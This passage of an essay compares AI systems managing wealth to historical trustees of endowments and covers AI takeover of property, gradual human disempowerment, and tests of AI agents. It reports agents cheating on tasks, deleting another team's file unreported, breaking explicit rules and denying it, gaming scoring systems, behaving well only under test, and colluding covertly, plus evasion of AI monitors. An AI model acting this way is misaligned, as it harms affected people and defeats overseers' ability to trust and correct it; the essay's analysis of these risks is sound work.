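Simon Lermen thinks most of this debate is irrelevant. In *On owning galaxies*, he argues that property depends on force, and that an AI far stronger than any state would have no more reason to honour a share certificate than the Spanish had to leave the Aztecs their gold. Even an AI that nominally respected contracts could persuade people to sign everything away. Multiple AIs might agree on property rules among themselves, but people would not be parties to it. He adds that an AI acting in humanity's interests would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it took over.

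The blogger Scott Alexander replied to him. Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, on Astral Codex Ten, had already listed reasons to doubt that ordinary property would survive, including the possibility that AI kills everyone. But he defends the survival of property as one scenario among several. AI companies train their models to follow a written specification that tells them to serve users and obey the law. If that training worked on much more powerful models, they would keep obeying property law, and the officials and executives in charge would have little time or motive to replace it.

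Another commenter replied that models which cheat at programming tasks have evidently not absorbed their specification. Alexander said he meant only that this kind of training might succeed in future. Their disagreement is partly about evidence, some of which is now available.

### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose out without any theft or revolt. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and the public's voluntary cooperation. This need helped persuade governments to build schools and extend the vote. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have much less reason to listen to its citizens.

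Human disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people remain well off but have little influence. In absolute disempowerment, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford even necessities. Relative disempowerment could become absolute, because people without influence could not stop the price of land from rising.

Political usefulness was also the best predictor of which endowments survived, so the history supports this argument better than the others. The comparison is only partial, however, because no state has ever been able to do without nearly all of its people. Even Henry VIII, who did not need monks, still needed most of his subjects.

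Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the theory leaves out resistance. He writes that its feedback loops all make matters worse and that people in it hardly react. He expects them to organise, form political movements and perhaps start serious conflicts, possibly before the technology arrives. This is a reasonable criticism of any forecast of smooth decline, but it doesn't show that the resistance would win, and Ottoman beneficiaries seldom organised at all.

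### Where the comparison with endowments holds

Several of these writers draw on the history of property. Millidge uses the aristocracy as an example. Trammell and Patel mention family trusts, the high returns of large university endowments and the old English practice of tying land to a line of heirs. Others apply the theory of trusteeship to AI directly. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) discusses whether AI assistants should owe their users the loyalty that a doctor owes a patient. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) studies a client who relies on a manager who relies on an AI. The parallels below with waqfs, almshouses and charitable trusts are this report's inferences from the earlier cases, not claims made by these writers.

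The first parallel is that the owners could not follow the accounts. Kulveit and colleagues expect markets to become too fast and complex for people to understand, leaving them like cattle on an industrial farm. The master who inspected the Bishop Estate could not examine all its deals, even though they were ordinary deals in land and gas. Watching the total value would not help much either. In the invented farm example, a beneficiary needed about 400 years to notice that someone was taking one percentage point a year. If returns varied twice as much, as they might in a fast-changing economy, noticing would take 1,600 years.

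Supervisors might also come to depend on the trustees. The justices who chose the Bishop Estate's trustees could not easily rule against them, and most directors of OpenAI's foundation also sit on the board of the company they oversee. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI-run companies would have a similar conflict. It would probably also need AI systems to explain the companies' accounts to its officials.

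Fixed terms would cause trouble sooner in a fast-growing economy. An economy growing 2% a year takes a century to become seven times as large, while one that doubled every year would take less than three years. Trammell and Patel consider returns as high as 100% a year. In such an economy, a deed could be as outdated after three years as a Bursa lending rate was after a hundred. Growiec and colleagues warn that a basic income fixed in money would quickly become irrelevant, as fixed doles and salaries did in England. Linking it to the total value of capital would solve this, but somebody would have to measure that value honestly.

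People who set up a trust or waqf have to choose between binding the trustee to fixed instructions and allowing it discretion. An AI trustee that never departed from its instructions would make this dilemma worse. Mutawallis, the managers of waqfs, found ways round their deeds, and some of their changes were sensible. An AI that followed the deed exactly would have kept running an empty caravanserai. If people gave the AI discretion instead, they would have to trust its judgement about things they could not assess.

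### Trustees that can take a test

AI trustees, unlike human ones, could be tested extensively before they are appointed. Developers can put an AI through thousands of invented situations, see what it does when it could steal, and retrain it. Nobody could have tested Francis North like this before appointing him master of St Cross.

Developers still have a lot of agent behavior to correct through retraining. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

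| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The range shows that some developers have reduced cheating to a low level, and that the choice of trustee would matter a great deal. But a low rate for each task can add up over a long appointment. If a trustee faced one such temptation a month and gave in 0.8% of the time, the chance of at least one lapse in ten years would be 62%. That lapse might be trivial or serious. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that cheating on small tasks is a warning about important ones. This is plausible but goes beyond what the scenarios measured.

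The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether models would break explicit rules during cybersecurity exercises without being prompted to cheat. All five did, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a forbidden action and then took it anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions that it treated as acceptable. Mythos Preview's behaviour closely resembles that of the mutawallis of Jerusalem, who could fit almost anyone into Hürrem's definition of the deserving.

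Faisal explains that some of the cheating Gray Swan measures targets the scoring system itself. An AI trustee with the same tendency would aim for a good score rather than a good result. If a court scored it on how closely it followed the deed, it might produce accounts as correct as those of St Cross while leaving the poor no better off.

Neither set of tests lasted for years, involved a fortune or covered an agent whose supervisors had lost the power to replace it. An AI might also behave well only because it recognises a test. Human trustees can also put on good behaviour for an inspection, but they cannot usually do so in every inspection for decades.

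Testing works better if trustees fail independently, as most mutawallis did. If one AI model managed millions of funds, a single flaw could harm them all in the same week, much as the Ottoman treasury could cut payments in several towns at once. Using several unrelated models would reduce this danger.

### AIs as auditors

AI could make auditing cheap enough for each beneficiary to have her own auditor. The Interior Department expected a full accounting for Native American landowners to cost several times what their accounts held. An AI could read every surviving lease for a small fraction of that cost, but it could not recover the leases that rats had destroyed.

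*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes companies that people own and AIs run. Its authors expect the AI managers to monitor the AIs under them closely, because a disloyal one could waste the company's money, and they expect companies with poor controls to go out of business. This is a convincing reason to think the managers would control the AIs under them, but they would be protecting the company's resources for their own goals. The trustees of the Bishop Estate presumably also wanted to know if an employee was stealing from it. The owners would still need an auditor that did not answer to the managers.

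AISI used an AI to look for cheating in its exercises. After several rounds of improvement, AISI still warned that this monitor may have missed some cases. Auditors might also collude with the trustees, as a mutawalli and a judge sometimes did. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents communicated and worked together covertly before an attack on another company in July. An auditor from a different developer, rewarded for each fault it found, would be harder to draw into collusion.

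### Owners who can still vote

Most absent beneficiaries had no political power. The dead and the children of Hawaii, for example, could not vote. Most adults in a democracy can vote, sue, join a party or change the law that governs their trustees. Unlike the poor of Istanbul, they could also write the rules for AI-managed capital before the trustees take over.

This is probably the most important difference, but it may not last. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, votes have the most influence while the government needs voters' work and taxes. People who wait to see whether AI trustees behave well may have less power to correct them by then. Millidge would act early by leaving long-term planning to humans and using AIs only for limited tasks. Assadi would do nearly the opposite and give AIs property. Voters would have to choose between these plans, or find a compromise, without having seen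 either work.

A vote also counts only in the voter's own country. If most AI companies are American or Chinese, voters in those countries may be able to tax them, but a farmer in Kenya won't be able to. Trammell and Patel expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones once cheap labour no longer attracts investment, and they call the hope of redistribution between countries utopian. The farmer would be in much the same position as the poor of Mecca and Medina, who received whatever the government of Algiers decided to send.
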